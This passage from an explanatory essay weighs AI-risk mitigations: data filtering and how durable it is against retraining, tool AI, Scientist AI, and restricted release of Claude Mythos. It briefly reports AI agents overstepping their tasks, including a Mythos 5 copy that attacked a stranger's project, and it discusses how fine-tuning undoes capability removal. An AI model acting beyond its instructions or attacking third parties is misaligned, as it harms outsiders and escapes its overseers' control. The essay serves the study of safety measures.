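| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

Suppression briefly trains the model, every 50 steps, to get worse at predicting medical text. It damaged the model's knowledge of biology somewhat more than filtering alone did. It was also 20 times harder to undo, but undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

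This looks much weaker than the resistance to 300 million tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differed. Relearning to predict medical articles at the level of a small unfiltered model is easier than relearning to answer specialised questions. Calling a method "tamper-resistant" therefore means little without specifying what the model had to relearn.

Filtering seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also filtered out medical knowledge, removing individual tokens from otherwise useful documents. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, matching the filtered model took about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered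 model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

In practice, developers sometimes filter much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from that language model's training text, and defers filtering for individual harms to future models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of two specialised biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, went further and left out large groups of viruses.

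### Persuasion is in almost everything

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* could start with a list of words because a document that mentions pathogens several times is probably about biology. Persuasion has no distinctive vocabulary, and a model can learn some persuasion from almost every kind of writing, including novels, history books and a child's message asking to stay up late.

Removing the most manipulative documents wouldn't be enough if a model could learn manipulation from the rest. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from short passages in a few of its English training documents. A filter that works on single tokens could remove the French words from an English page, but persuasion is harder to filter this way because it is hard to say which words to remove from, for example, a love letter.

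O'Brien and colleagues suggest another reason their success might not carry over. They distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works well only for precise knowledge, because models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. None of these experiments tested persuasion. But persuasion draws on general knowledge and fluent writing, as the experiments on political opinion showed, and a readiness to manipulate is a propensity. Both seem quite different from a set of facts about viruses, so filtering may not work as well on them.

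Even a filter that worked would have drawbacks. A model that knew nothing about manipulation might fail to warn someone that a message claiming to be from their bank was a fraud, and it would be worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories. Someone would also have to decide which political speeches count as manipulative. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that modern filters can remove viewpoints as well as facts. It adds that people who alter public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

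A developer could still leave out a narrow set of texts, such as manuals for con artists. This would have few drawbacks but probably little benefit, since extra training on persuasive conversations hardly changed how persuasive models were.

### Looking up what nobody taught

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but an agent with a search tool can look up what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. Their filtered models did well when given the summary. A safeguard added after training reduced this performance, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with access to the text.

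The researchers point out that when dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it without the AI, so the model adds little. This is reassuring about misuse but not about an agent that oversteps its task on its own, because the agent does the searching and also acts on what it finds. Withholding knowledge from such an agent therefore works only if someone also restricts what it can read.

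### Tool AI

Some researchers now propose following the spirit of the old advice by building a different kind of system. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, Tegmark argued for "tool AI", which would solve particular problems without becoming smarter than people at almost everything. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him calling artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

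Keep The Future Human, an online essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes tool AI in terms of autonomy, generality and capability. The danger lies in combining all three. An auction-bidding program acts on its own but does only one thing, while a small language model can discuss anything but isn't very capable. Aguirre claims that tools could give people almost everything they want from AI. The biology models that leave out viruses are a fair example of such tools, since a model can help design a medicine without being able to write an email.

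Critics reply that calling a system a tool doesn't make it safe. A capable enough tool might still acquire resources or influence because they help with its task, and people could do great harm with a tool that obeyed them perfectly. Tegmark answers the first objection by defining tool AI as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control doesn't qualify. This makes the proposal consistent, but it leaves open whether anyone can provide such a guarantee for a system as useful as today's coding agents. The definition also doesn't address the harm people could do with a tool they control.

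### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international report, would withhold goals instead of knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but doesn't act in it. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, or as a guardrail that judges whether an agent's next action is dangerous. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Its guiding idea is that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another, so it could know all about persuasion but have no reason to persuade anyone.

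*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and that the proposed way of building it falls short in theory and in practice. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio responds to the worry about hidden goals. He argues that predictors that behave like agents are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the mathematical safety case that his team set out in July 2026.

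The argument from rarity is unconvincing because training doesn't pick a predictor at random. It searches for predictors that score well, and it could find a rare kind if that kind scored better. A simpler problem is that someone could build an agent from an honest predictor that has no goals, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a program carry out each answer.

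### Releasing the strongest models to a few

Restricted release is the only one of the three proposals that leading companies have adopted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare.

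By June more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Both have the skill, so the public's protection depends on Fable's safeguards.

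*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove the skill itself. A core model is trained with small modules for sensitive subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, and the developer can switch off a module for ordinary users and leave it on for vetted ones. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, and one training run replaced five. But the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted such text, not whether it could hack. Opus 5's progress suggests that a model that programs well would pick up some hacking ability even without that module.

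The main objection to restricted release is that others will soon offer similar abilities to everyone. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather governments improved the security of their systems. In AISI's tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The open models may also refuse few harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that one of them, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

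Defenders of restricted release can accept all this, because a delay is still useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Uren himself gives another argument for restricted release when he observes that a request to test a company's defences looks the same whether it comes from a security consultant or a criminal. A filter therefore can't judge the request without knowing who is asking, and vetting users provides some of that information.

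Axios raises a different concern, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and profit from doing so. Anthropic still chooses which defenders it helps, but it has since widened access and offered $35 million in credits, mostly for securing open-source software, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

Restricted release also does little to prevent overreach. It controls who gives a model its instructions, and in the incidents of 2026 those people were researchers who meant no harm. AISI would pass vetting, yet its copy of Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project.

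### Ignored or unworkable?

Tegmark thinks the advice was sound and companies chose to ignore it. He still thinks AGI can be prevented, and Bengio also thinks developers could turn away from agents. Uren's account of open models, by contrast, supports accepting that the abilities are already available and preparing for them. They are partly talking about different times. In 2023 an agreement among a few companies might have covered nearly all the most capable models. By 2026 it would also have had to cover developers whose open models were only months behind.

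The argument that the advice was never workable is strongest for persuasion. In 2023 nobody had shown that filtering could durably remove even a well-defined subject from a large model, and nobody has yet shown it for persuasion. The argument is weakest for internet access, since companies could always have withheld it. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all restricted internet access in their tests after the incidents, which took some extra time and made the tests somewhat less realistic.

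Coding falls between the other two. A developer could have left it out, but programmers had been trying GitHub Copilot since 2021, and customers wanted tools like it. If only one company had left coding out, it would have lost those customers to rivals, whose models would have learned to code anyway. Leaving it out would also have deprived defenders of its benefits, including Mythos Preview's discovery of software flaws. Tegmark's advice against teaching AI to code could hardly have worked unless companies had also followed a separate rule on his list, against starting an arms race.
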